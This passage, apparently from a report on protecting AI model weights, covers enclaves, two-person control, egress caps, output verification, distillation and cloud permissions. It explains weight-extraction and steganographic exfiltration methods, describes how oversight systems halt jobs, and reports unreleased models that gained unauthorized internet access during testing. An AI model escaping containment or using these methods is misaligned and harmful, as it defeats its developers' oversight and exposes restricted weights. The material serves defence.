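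A developer can't add such features later, because manufacturers have to build them into the chip's design. Thiergart and colleagues therefore advise companies to write them into purchase contracts years ahead. When the chips arrive, the developer should test a sample to check that the host can't read protected memory, that the attestation is valid and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic give no figures for how much this protection slows a model down. The accelerator multiplies decrypted numbers at its normal speed, so most of the slowdown should come from encrypting the data that crosses the boundary. For a model that fits on one chip, that data is the weights, which are loaded once, and a few kilobytes per prompt. A frontier model runs on many chips that exchange intermediate results for every token, and encrypting those links could slow it much more. The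 developer should measure the slowdown on the full model with the links encrypted, because a test on one chip leaves out the traffic most likely to cause it.

### When permitted operations leak together

An accelerator runs a model as a long sequence of small operations, such as copying a block of numbers, multiplying two matrices, or encrypting a result and sending it out. Reviewers can check and sign each operation, but the host machine usually decides the order in which they run. An attacker who controls the host could therefore use signed operations to copy some weights into the memory reserved for answers and then send them out. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent it.

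A harmless-looking operation can reveal the weights if someone repeats it. Suppose a service multiplies a matrix of weights W by any list of numbers x that a user sends, and returns Wx. If x has a 1 in the third position and zeros everywhere else, the result is exactly the third column of W. A user can therefore copy a 10,000-column matrix with 10,000 requests, even though the service has no command for reading weights.

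Thiergart and colleagues see promise in two remedies. The first is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator's firmware checks that operations run in an approved order and the main processor doesn't have to be trusted. The second, for a developer that doesn't want to depend on a chip manufacturer, is to merge many small operations into one larger program, verify that the whole program can't leak weights, and sign only that program. This takes more engineering, and the developer still has to verify that running the merged programs in a different order is safe.

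Both remedies are probably easier to apply to inference, which repeats much the same sequence for every token, than to the work of researchers, who change the sequence all the time. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether either remedy is feasible for training, fine-tuning and studying a model's internals.

### Requiring a second person

Even with a narrow interface, someone occasionally has to repair an enclave, replace a key or move a model. For such cases, the two-party control that Anthropic reported in May 2025 requires a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically.

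Each part makes up for a weakness in the others. A physical key is harder to steal remotely than a password. The stated reason gives the approver something to judge and leaves a record for investigators. Expiry keeps an approval for one repair from becoming standing access. Anthropic also expected its security team to have fewer places to watch for an attack.

Anthropic also planned to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its security controls, but did not say how many there were or whether any affected access to weights. An outsider judging such a system should ask for the list of bypasses, because an attacker will look for those before trying to deceive two people. The company has since promised to maintain or improve its 2025 protections, but that promise doesn't show how the approval system works today.

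Thiergart and colleagues require at least one of the two people to come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. They also want technical enforcement, which could mean approval software or splitting a key so that neither person holds all of it. A simple way to split a key K is to generate a random string R of the same length and compute

S = K ⊕ R

where ⊕ compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. One person holds R and the other holds S. Either string alone looks completely random, but S ⊕ R gives back K. An administrator who can edit approval software might be able to switch off the second approval, whereas no change to the software will produce K from R alone.

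Splitting the key achieves little if the two people combine their halves on a laptop, because the laptop then has the whole key and could keep it. They should send the halves separately to an attested machine, which uses the key and erases it.

The approval should also name a specific action, such as "install build 4471 on the enclave", so that a second person can check it. If the request is for "access to the weights for two hours", the approver can't know what the colleague will do in that time. Besides direct access, the actions that need two people include signing code for the enclave, changing the list of approved fingerprints, editing the key service's rules and adding a new approver. This last requirement is easy to forget, but without it one administrator could make a friend or their own second account an approver.

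The US government catalogue behind the SL5 draft warns that requiring a second approval can be dangerous when people have to act immediately. A sensible rule would let any one authorized person stop a model but require two to restart it.

### Research without a copy of the weights

Researchers who study a model's internals need to see its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer, and researchers who fine-tune a model need to change its weights. Under the SL5 draft, both kinds of work take place in the enclave with signed code, which could slow them down badly. If each variation of an experiment needed a day of review, a researcher who would otherwise try 30 in an afternoon might wait 30 working days.

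A developer can avoid much of this by reviewing one general service and letting researchers send it experiments as data. Two existing tools work roughly this way. With Tinker, a training service from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, the researcher's own program decides what to do next and calls a few remote functions that process a batch of examples, update the model or generate text. With nnsight, an open-source library from an academic project, researchers write ordinary-looking code that reads or changes a model's activations. The library turns the code into a description of the operations, and a remote server runs them and returns the values the researcher asked to save.

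| | Tinker | nnsight |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher sends | Training examples and settings | Operations on activations |
| The researcher receives | Measures of progress, generated text and the trained add-on | The saved values |
| Change needed for a restricted model | Keep the add-on in the enclave | Limit the operations and the size of the results |

Both are useful evidence that researchers can do detailed work on a model that runs on someone else's machines. They are weaker evidence about security because their makers built them mainly around open-weight models, whose weights didn't need to be kept secret. Tinker trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and lets users download it. For a restricted model, the developer would store the adapter in the enclave and give the researcher a reference that permits only its use.

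An interface to activations needs more changes. If a researcher can set the input to one layer and read its output, the column-by-column method may recover that layer's weights. The service could accept only ordinary text as input, which would make this attack much harder but would also rule out some legitimate experiments.

Activations also take up a lot of space. If a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, that is 2 megabytes per token. A legitimate experiment on 500,000 tokens would then produce a terabyte, as much data as the weights of some large models, and the developer would struggle to tell it from weight theft by size. It is better to do the analysis in the enclave and export only the result. For example, if the researcher only wants to know whether the model recognises that a prompt is dangerous, the service can return one number per prompt.

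A training interface has a different weakness, because further training can remove a model's safeguards. A researcher who can train a restricted model and then query it may be able to get dangerous answers without direct access to the weights. Permission to train should be separate from permission to query the resulting model, and permission to query should have its own quota and monitoring.

Some work can't be done through any fixed interface, such as inventing a new kind of layer or writing faster code for the accelerators. Researchers can do most of that on small models outside the enclave and submit only the finished version for signing. The drawback is that they find out later when an idea fails on the large model. The effect on research is hard to estimate because nobody records the experiments that researchers decide not to run.

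### OpenAI's research clusters

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to outside systems during internal cybersecurity testing. This became known as the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then had to restrict clusters that its researchers were already using. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes the changes as an attempt to keep unreleased systems from taking unauthorized actions online.

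According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could resume. Some restarted under the new controls, while others needed further changes.

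This applies the SL5 draft's refuse-by-default rule to jobs instead of programs. The developer can start sooner because it doesn't need a complete inventory before it stops everything. It builds the inventory as people ask for their jobs back, and any job that nobody asks for can stay off.

The new requirements included stronger isolation for any job that runs model-written code and for software that a model's output might compromise. OpenAI designed the network controls so that compromising one job or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, though it didn't say by how much.

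OpenAI reported that the changes caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a significant number of jobs were still paused on August 18. It moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first. Monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models, though this varied widely between jobs. The company had also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

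OpenAI had another reason besides the incident to add safeguards and pause training. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company says the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had separately concluded that Astra, another unreleased model, posed a critical cybersecurity risk, and its policy required a pause at that point. A developer with less dangerous models might be able to make similar changes with less disruption.

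The August controls did not close every route. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. The controls had either missed something or not yet been applied to every job. Campbell (2026) reported in October, in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, that the company then decided to end all internet access during frontier training, a cruder rule than reviewing each connection but much easier to check.

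By November, OpenAI also had a central system for stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks every research job that runs a model and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. When the job next requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if someone has stopped it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes the delay to cached permission checks and adds that OpenAI is working to make the halt immediate.

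In 35 seconds, a large job with a thousand agents, each writing 50 tokens a second, would produce 1.75 million tokens. But detection is likely to take longer than the halt. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flagged a problem. Staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the job. Control Room shortens this delay if the monitoring system pauses a job itself, which 凤凰网 reports it can do for serious risks.

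Halting a model's output also doesn't undo what the model has already done. If an agent has started a program on another machine, somebody has to stop that program separately.

If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests that depend on it until it is working again. An attacker therefore can't keep a job running by disabling the system that would stop it. But an ordinary fault could stop all of OpenAI's frontier research at once, and engineers under pressure to restore service may want to bypass the check. Any such override should require two people and expire within hours, or it will become the easiest way to keep a forbidden job running.

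## Limiting what leaves through permitted channels

A permission check determines whether a program may read the weights, but not where the program sends them afterward. The serving program has to read the weights and send data out, so an attacker who takes it over has the permissions needed to steal them. Authorized users are a different problem, because they can save the model's answers and train another model on them.

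### How long a copy takes

An egress limit is a cap on how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. It doesn't depend on recognising stolen weights, so it works even if the attacker has encrypted or disguised them. It relies on the weights being very large:

time to copy = size ÷ rate

A terabyte is 8 trillion bits. At 100 megabits per second, it takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours, to send.

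| Outgoing rate | 1 terabyte | 250 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 6 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days |
| 32 kilobits per second | 8 years | 2 years |

The right-hand column matters because a thief doesn't have to send the weights at full size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) found that attackers could compress weights enough to shorten the copying time considerably. A developer should therefore base the cap on the smallest copy that would still be useful to a thief.

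Slowing the copy also gives the developer more time to notice it. Suppose, for illustration, that the security team has a 5% chance each day of spotting the theft. A thief has about a 95% chance of finishing undetected if the copy takes 22 hours, 31% if it takes 23 days, and under 1% if it takes 93 days. If nobody is looking for thefts, the cap only delays the loss.

The cap has to apply to the total amount of data that leaves. If 10,000 machines can each send 1 megabit per second, an attacker who controls them all can send a terabyte in about 13 minutes. Logs, crash reports and backups have to count toward the total too. If the developer exempts backups because they are large, an attacker can send the weights to wherever the backups go.

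### Caps and ordinary traffic

A developer can't set the cap below the traffic that the model's users need. A service that sends 10 billion tokens a day, at about 4 bytes each, sends 40 gigabytes a day. An attacker who replaced all those answers with weights could send a terabyte in 25 days. The cap also has to accommodate the busiest hour. If traffic in that hour is twice the average and the cap stays at that level all day, the attacker could send a terabyte in less than two weeks.

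Output caps therefore suit internal models better than mass-market ones. If a developer wants copying a 250-gigabyte model to take two years, by which time the model may be obsolete, it can allow at most 32 kilobits of output per second. That is about 86 million tokens a day, which is probably plenty for a few hundred people reading answers. The mass-market service would need more than 100 times as much.

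Some internal models, however, have heavy traffic. A thousand AI agents writing 50 tokens a second each produce 1.6 megabits per second, or a terabyte in 58 days. Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce such traffic, including keeping data-heavy work inside the weight enclave, exporting only the results, and removing the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. If 19 of every 20 tokens are reasoning, removing them allows a cap 20 times lower, at which a terabyte would take more than three years to leave. Any monitoring system that reads the reasoning would then also have to run inside the enclave.

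They also suggest having the restricted model export only a plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside would carry out. This reduces outgoing data the most, but the experiment may suffer if those models misunderstand the plan.

### Caps in practice

In May 2025, Anthropic reported that it had put "preliminary" egress controls, which limit outgoing data, on the systems that hold its weights. It described these controls as more experimental than most of its other new protections, which it called established practice. Staff first had to find out how data was leaving, and Anthropic said this work had already improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

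The limits were not yet strict enough to rely on. Anthropic expected them to become low enough "over time" that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had largely compromised its systems. It didn't publish the limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would have taken.

Anthropic also saw the controls as preparation for moving its weights to networks with no outside connection, in case that became necessary. But in a 2026 log of changes to its safety plans, it wrote that early discussions had made it sceptical that such networks would be feasible within one to two years, although it still planned to complete the first phase of the work. Anthropic thinks powerful AI may arrive in that period. If it is right about both, it will have to protect very dangerous weights on connected networks, where egress limits matter more.

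The SL5 draft calls for a hardware-enforced cap on outgoing data. An attacker who controlled the serving machine could remove any limit the machine set on its own traffic, but a separate device, or an outgoing link that can't physically carry more data, would still enforce the cap. Thiergart and colleagues want the cap to hold even when every other defence has failed and nobody has noticed the attack. They also call for monitoring, including a running account of each system's bandwidth use.

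Their main assumption is that the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave. Where that isn't true, they say, the developer needs other controls. The assumption fails for the mass-market service, whose answers add up to the size of the weights in less than a month.

### Checking that answers are genuine

A developer with too much traffic for a low cap can instead check whether the traffic is what it appears to be. An attacker on a serving machine might use steganography to hide weights in ordinary-looking answers, for example by writing "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. Simple filters can catch long strings of numbers or very unlikely wording, but a careful attacker can avoid both.

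*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes rerunning the model to check whether it would have produced the same answer. This is possible because the randomness in a model's answers is usually artificial. At each step, the model gives every possible token a probability, and the serving program picks one using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the model, the prompt and the seed can work out which token the program should have picked.

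The check works like this:

1. A gateway between the serving machines and the outside world records each prompt, answer and seed, along with the version of the model.
2. A separate verification server picks some of these records at random, so the attacker can't tell which answers it will check.
3. It passes the prompt and the whole answer through the model once, which gives the probabilities at every position.
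4. It uses the seed to work out which token should have come next at each position, and compares that with the token in the answer.
5. It reports answers with too many unlikely tokens to the security team.

Step 3 is more efficient than generating the answer again, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once. Rinberg and colleagues put the gain at three to five times for short texts and more for long ones. They compare this with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that would let the verifier skip the rerun but takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of Llama 2.

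Two honest runs don't always match exactly. Computers round fractions as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can change with the number of other requests the machine is processing. When two tokens are almost tied, this may be enough to change which one is chosen. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens were close enough for this to matter.

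The verifier has to accept either token in such cases, and this is where an attacker can still hide data. If it would accept *n* different tokens at some position, the attacker's choice among them can carry at most

log₂ *n* bits

The amount of data an attacker can hide in a model's output depends on how many tokens are acceptable at each position. The attacker can send nothing where only one token is acceptable, one bit where two are, and nearly 17 bits where any token from a 100,000-token vocabulary is. If 2% of positions allow two tokens and the rest allow one, the average is 0.02 bits per token, or about 0.1% of what a free choice would carry. This calculation doesn't depend on how the attacker encodes the data, so the defender doesn't have to anticipate particular encoding methods.

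Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. They had to loosen the check slightly because it rated about 0.1% of the largest model's honest tokens as highly suspicious. With that model, an attacker avoiding detection could send less than 0.5% of what an unchecked channel would carry, making theft at least 200 times slower. They estimate that stealing a terabyte through a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of one. If the same reduction held for the service with 10 billion tokens a day, the theft would take almost 14 years instead of 25 days.

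The false alarm rate is less clear, because the paper's abstract gives a rate below one in 100 while the text gives one in 10,000. If the service checked 1% of its tokens, the first rate would produce up to a million false alarms a day and the second about 10,000. At either rate, the security team would need to look for patterns across many tokens, and Rinberg and colleagues leave open how to do this. An attacker might hide the data in one account's answers or spread it across thousands of accounts, and a rule that detects the first approach well could miss the second.

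Checking even a small share of the traffic can reveal a large theft. If one answer in 100 contains hidden data, a random sample of 1,000 answers has only a 0.004% chance of including none of them. The verifier must still distinguish answers that contain hidden data from normal answers that look suspicious because of rounding.

The method also works only if the attacker cannot alter the gateway's records, predict the sample or compromise the verification server. If both servers run the same software, one flaw could expose both, so the developer may need to build the verification server separately or run a version of the code that predates the attack. The developer also has to keep the records long enough to check them, which may conflict with promises to delete customers' prompts.

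The check also does not cover routes other than the content of the answers, such as stolen disks or signals hidden in response timing. Models with more than 30 billion weights might behave differently, and an attacker could look for prompts that produce more near-ties than ordinary conversations do. The tests did not include speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to accept or reject.

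By default, the system detects hidden data after it has left. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that a developer could instead hold each answer until it passes the check, and generate it again if it fails. This would prevent more leaks but delay answers for every customer. A developer might accept the delay for a restricted model and check only a sample of answers from its public models. The checks are also useful day to day because they flag answers that a software bug has corrupted.

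### Learning from permitted answers

A customer who saves answers to train another model gets through all of these checks. The answers are genuine, so they pass verification. A billion tokens take up about 4 gigabytes, or 0.4% of a terabyte, so a cap designed to protect the weights won't stop the customer either.

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. Developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method". A retailer that trains a small model to sort its email, using a large model's answers, is doing much the same thing technically as a laboratory that copies a rival's model. People also buy access to a model to learn from its answers, so it would be odd to treat learning as an attack in itself.

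Anthropic objects to laboratories that distil its models without permission, using fake accounts to get around its terms of service and its regional restrictions on Claude. It also argues that the resulting models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against helping with weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping cheaper competitors, but the argument about safeguards doesn't depend on that. A model learns from its training examples, and someone collecting examples of how to do things has little reason to include refusals.

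In an April 2026 memo, the US government similarly accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of extracting abilities from American models on an industrial scale (WYSU, 2026). The Chinese embassy called the claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the government's plan to counter the practice would worry China's AI laboratories.

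On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a much more detailed advisory. They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Moonshot AI, for example, allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy, though they too call it "legitimate and useful" in AI research generally.

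According to the advisory, the companies sent requests through the developers' own services, cloud providers and resellers that hide who is asking. They also used a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of programmers. If a developer blocked one route, the companies' software automatically switched to another.

The advisory says that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and months after R1's release early that year. Those two models could have contributed only to later versions of DeepSeek's models. This discrepancy doesn't refute the general accusation, which agrees with what Anthropic had reported from its own records, but it is a reason not to rely on every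 item in the lists.

### What quotas, identity checks and detection can do

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. Some accounts may have been used far more than the average, but a quota low enough to stop such a campaign would probably also block many paying customers.

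A quota forces a company that wants millions of answers to obtain more accounts, and identity checks make each account more expensive. If a fake account costs $2 to create, 24,000 of them cost $48,000, a small amount for an AI company. If each account needs a real business with verifiable documents, the cost could be hundreds of times higher. But transfer stations and stolen keys provide access through someone else's verified account, so the developer also has to look at how customers use the model.

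The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions with unusually heavy use, and traffic on the scale of a large company. They also want model developers, cloud providers and resellers to compare their records. A campaign that sends a tenth of its requests through each of ten companies may look unremarkable to each one. Sharing records could reveal the campaign, but would also expose more information about innocent customers.

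They also recommend subtly altering a model's answers when a developer suspects distillation, to make them less useful for training. The other side may then not realise it needs to switch accounts, but the advisory says the Chinese companies already test the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures. If users were flagged by mistake, a hospital or a programmer would get worse answers without knowing it, and an outside evaluator could draw false conclusions about how dangerous a model is. A developer should probably exempt evaluators from this measure, or tell them when it applies.

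Hiding a model's reasoning is less risky, because it leaves the final answer intact. The advisory lists extracting reasoning among the companies' more advanced methods, so the reasoning is presumably worth more to them than the answers alone. Hiding it also makes it harder for customers to check how the model reached its conclusion.

Together, these measures may achieve a good deal. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported in October that, on early evidence, new methods had reduced the data that distillers collected by about 90% to 99%. Applied to 16 million exchanges, a 90% reduction would leave 1.6 million and a 99% reduction would leave 160,000, a tenfold difference. Anthropic can also measure only the distillation it detects, so the true reduction is smaller if some distillers now pass as ordinary customers.

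Least privilege can reduce how much users can learn from a restricted model. The developer can approve fewer customers, limit each to one project, and return only a score or a yes-or-no answer where that is enough. An evaluator with a quota of 200,000 tokens a day could still collect 50 million tokens in 250 working days, or 25,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each. If those answers all concerned dangerous chemistry, they could make a useful training set for a model that specialises in it.

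Narrowing an evaluator's credential further can't stop them from leaking the model's answers, because they need to read the answers to judge them. The developer also can't attach a condition to the credential that still applies after an answer has left its system. It can require the evaluator to read the answers on a machine that doesn't allow copying, but a determined person can photograph the screen. The developer then depends on a contract and on having chosen a trustworthy evaluator.

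## Setting cloud permissions and removing the excess

A developer that rents its computers usually keeps its weights in the cloud provider's storage, so the provider's permission system controls who can copy them. Most published research on these systems concerns Amazon Web Services (AWS). Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud also use roles and policies, though their rules differ in detail.

### How AWS decides a request

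Every request to AWS specifies an operation and a resource, such as reading one file in a bucket (a named storage container). AWS checks the request against policies, which are lists of statements that allow or deny particular operations on particular resources. A statement can also include a condition, such as that the request must come from a certain range of network addresses.

AWS refuses every request by default, except those from the root user, an account's original login with full access. Anyone else needs a policy statement that explicitly allows the request, and an explicit denial overrides any statement that allows it.

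AWS can grant permission through a policy on the requester's identity or a policy on the resource, so it stores the access matrix both by row and by column. Within a single account, either policy is enough, according to AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account*. Suppose the policy on a weights bucket names only the serving program, but an engineer in the same account has a role that permits reading every bucket. The engineer can read the weights, but someone who checks only the bucket's policy won't see that.

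The developer can fix this with an explicit denial or by moving the bucket to another account. A request from one account to another needs permission from both accounts, as Barking Iguana's *How IAM Policy Evaluation Actually Works* explains.

Other policies set a ceiling and grant nothing themselves. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* describes permissions boundaries, which cap what an identity's own policy can give it. Organisation-level policies do the same for whole accounts, and AWS lets a denial in one of them override permission granted anywhere below. The full rule for reading a file is therefore:

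| Requester's account | AWS allows the request if |
|---|---|
| Same as the bucket's | No policy denies it, every ceiling permits it, and the identity's policy *or* the bucket's policy allows it |
| Different | No policy denies it, every ceiling permits it, and the identity's policy *and* the bucket's policy allow it |

If the developer encrypts the bucket with a key that AWS manages separately, AWS also checks whether the requester may use the key. Someone with permission to read the bucket but not to decrypt its contents gets an error instead of the weights.

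### Roles and the Capital One breach

People and programs usually act through roles. Each role has a policy that sets what it can do and a trust policy that lists who can take it on. Whoever takes on a role gets credentials that expire within hours.

A trust policy can name another company's account, which is how outside vendors get access to their customers' systems. A vendor often uses one identity for all its customers, so a dishonest customer could turn it into a confused deputy by asking it to use another customer's role. To prevent this, the trust policy can require an external ID, a value the vendor uses for only one customer. TechRadar's *AWS, Azure and Google Cloud credentials from old accounts are putting businesses* reports that 2% of the vendor roles in a 2024 survey by Datadog, a monitoring company, did not require one.

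A program on a rented server gets its role's credentials from the metadata service, which has an internal address that outsiders can't reach directly. In 2019 an attacker found a misconfigured firewall server at Capital One, an American bank, that would forward requests to any address the attacker chose. The attacker used it to send a request to the metadata service and got back the credentials for the server's role. That role could list and read the bank's storage buckets, which is access a firewall rarely needs.

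Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) report in *Permissions on the Loose* that a wildcard, a symbol that makes a policy apply to every resource, exposed more than 700 buckets.

The credentials' short life did not help, because files can be copied quickly. AWS has since added a version of the metadata service that requires a program to obtain a session token first, which a simple forwarded request can't do. A policy could also have refused requests from outside the bank's network. But an attacker who controlled the whole server could have passed both checks, and only a narrower role would then have protected the files.

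### A storage link that lasted until 2051

In July 2020, Microsoft AI researchers shared training data by posting a link to it on GitHub, a site for publishing code. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token. Whoever creates such a link can make it read-only, restrict it to one file and choose when it expires, according to SC Media.

A SAS token works much like a capability, but TechTarget reports that this one gave full control of the whole storage account, so anyone who found it could delete and overwrite files as well as read them. The account held 38 terabytes of private data. Wiz, the security company that found the link, reports in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* that the data included backups of two employees' workstations, with passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2023), Microsoft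 said that the link had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk.

The link was due to expire on October 5, 2021. According to a Security Affairs timeline, its expiry date was changed to 2051 the next day, and Microsoft cancelled the link in June 2023, two days after Wiz reported it. The original date would have ended the exposure about 20 months sooner. Other researchers may well have still needed the training data, which would justify renewing read access to those files but not full control of everything else. Whoever renews a credential should therefore review its permissions as well as its expiry date.

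Wiz also noted that Azure had no central way to track these links. If the creator did not tie a link to a stored policy in advance, the owner generally has to replace the account's key to cancel it, which also cancels every other link signed with that key. Switching off these links altogether is simpler for storage that holds weights.

### Forged credentials and Storm-0558

Permissions only work if the cloud provider can verify who is making a request. In 2023 the Chinese espionage group Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge the tokens that show a user has logged in. SC Media reports that the group got into more than 500 mailboxes at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary's. According to The Stack, the group downloaded 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

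Trimming permissions would not have stopped this attack, because Microsoft's mail service treated the attackers as the mailbox owners, who need permission to read their own mail.

Microsoft created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and should have revoked it in March 2021, according to Vumetric's *Microsoft still unsure how hackers stole MSA key in 2023 Exchange attack* (2024). The mail service also accepted the consumer key for business and government accounts. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated the intrusion, concluded that it "should never have happened". Microsoft still could not establish how the group stole the key. It suspected a link to a 2021 intrusion by the same group but gave the board no specific evidence.

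A developer's login service has a similar key, and anyone who can copy it can impersonate any employee who reads the weights. A count of the people who can reach the weights should therefore include that service's administrators. The key should stay in hardware that signs with it but never releases it, and each service should accept only the keys meant for it.

### How much access goes unused

The largest surveys come from companies that sell tools for finding excess permissions: Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023) and *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024), and Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Cloud Threat Report, Volume 6* (2022). Yeboah-Duako and Datta, both academics, took a smaller sample but examined what each application's code needs. In *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues (2024), all then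 at AWS, closely studied a handful of roles using data that coworkers there volunteered.

| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 (vendor data) | Over 500 risk assessments | Identities used 1% of their permissions |
| Microsoft, 2024 (vendor data) | 209 million identities | Identities used 2% of their permissions |
| Palo Alto Networks, 2022 (vendor data) | 680,000 identities at 200 organisations | 99% had excess permissions |
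| Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026 (academic) | 789 open-source applications on AWS | 48% had permissions their code didn't need |
| D’Antoni and colleagues, 2024 (AWS staff) | 11 roles in 4 AWS accounts | A tool could remove 76% of permitted operations on average |

The 99% figure is less alarming than it looks, because Palo Alto Networks' *IAM Your Defense Against Cloud Threats* defines permissions as excessive if they go unused for 60 days, and an identity apparently needs only a few of those to count toward the 99%. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) repeats the figure with the same 680,000 identities, so it is probably restating the 2022 result.

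Microsoft's 1% figure for permissions used depends heavily on administrators. More than half of the identities in its 2023 report had every permission on every resource, and the three big clouds offered over 40,000 permissions between them. An administrator with all 40,000 would have to use 400 of them to reach 1%. By the next report the total was 51,000, so an administrator using the same 400 would have dropped to about 0.8%.

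Half of the identities could do everything, which is more worrying. Microsoft also found that over 70% of AWS accounts had at least one server with access to every storage bucket, the weakness that made the Capital One breach so large.

Yeboah-Duako and Datta found that the median application had nine permissions and needed one. (They give two different averages for the same applications, so the median is safer to use.) The 184 applications that used wildcards for operations held about 98% of all the permissions in the study. Permissions that could help an attacker gain more access were present in 93 applications, or 12% of the sample (the paper gives 18.8%), and only 19 of those applications needed them.

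Ready-made policies are another source of excess permissions. In Palo Alto Networks' data, policies written by AWS granted 2,320 permissions on average, compared with 491 for the reusable policies that customers wrote themselves.

Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), another vendor survey, shows how long access lasts, though it doesn't measure excess permissions. Among AWS users with access keys, the share whose key was more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. It also found that the share of organisations running servers in their management account, which controls all their other accounts, rose from 9% to 14% in a year.

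None of these surveys compares breached organisations with similar unbreached ones, so they can't show how many thefts removing excess permissions would prevent. Palo Alto Networks reports that identity weaknesses mattered in almost 90% of its investigations, but that category includes stolen passwords and hijacked sessions, and its investigators mostly see organisations that already have a security problem.

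### What an unused permission proves

If a log shows no use of a permission for 90 days, the permission may still be necessary. Suppose a team restores a backup of the weights once a year on average, at unpredictable times. The chance that a 90-day log contains no restoration is

e^(−90/365) ≈ 78%

A developer that removed every unused permission would therefore probably remove this one, and find out during the next emergency.

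The log may also be incomplete. By default, AWS's activity log records changes to a bucket but not reads of the individual files in it. A developer has to turn on logging of file reads before trimming permissions, or the weights will look unused.

The use of a permission also doesn't prove that it is needed. D'Antoni and colleagues assume that the log contains no malicious requests. If an attacker or an old script has been reading the weights every night, a tool that learns from the log will preserve that access.

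For weights, the biggest limitation of removing unused permissions is that the serving program reads the weights all the time, so it must keep that permission. Trimming might remove 99 permissions the program never uses and leave the one most useful to a thief. The percentage removed is therefore a poor measure of how safe the weights are. It is better to count the identities that can still read them and check what else each one can do.

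Analysing a program's code avoids some of these problems. The code of a program that restores backups contains the restore request even if nobody has run the program this year. AWS's *IAM Policy Autopilot adds Java support and Terraform-aware policy generation* (2026) describes an open-source tool that drafts a policy from a program's code, for developers to refine.

But code analysis can miss requests that a program makes through someone else's library. Yeboah-Duako and Datta tested their trimmed policies on five applications and found one function that failed for this reason. Others failed for reasons unrelated to the trimming, such as faults in the test environment. A developer can check both the code and the log, and remove a permission without much discussion if it appears in neither. If it appears in only one, someone should find out why.

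### Repairing a weights bucket

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting weights, restricting access by role and keeping them on secure servers instead of local devices. On AWS, a developer could do this in the following order:

1. Move the weights to an account that holds nothing else, so that a broad role in another account no longer opens the bucket by itself. This must not be the management account, which AWS's organisation-level policies don't restrict.
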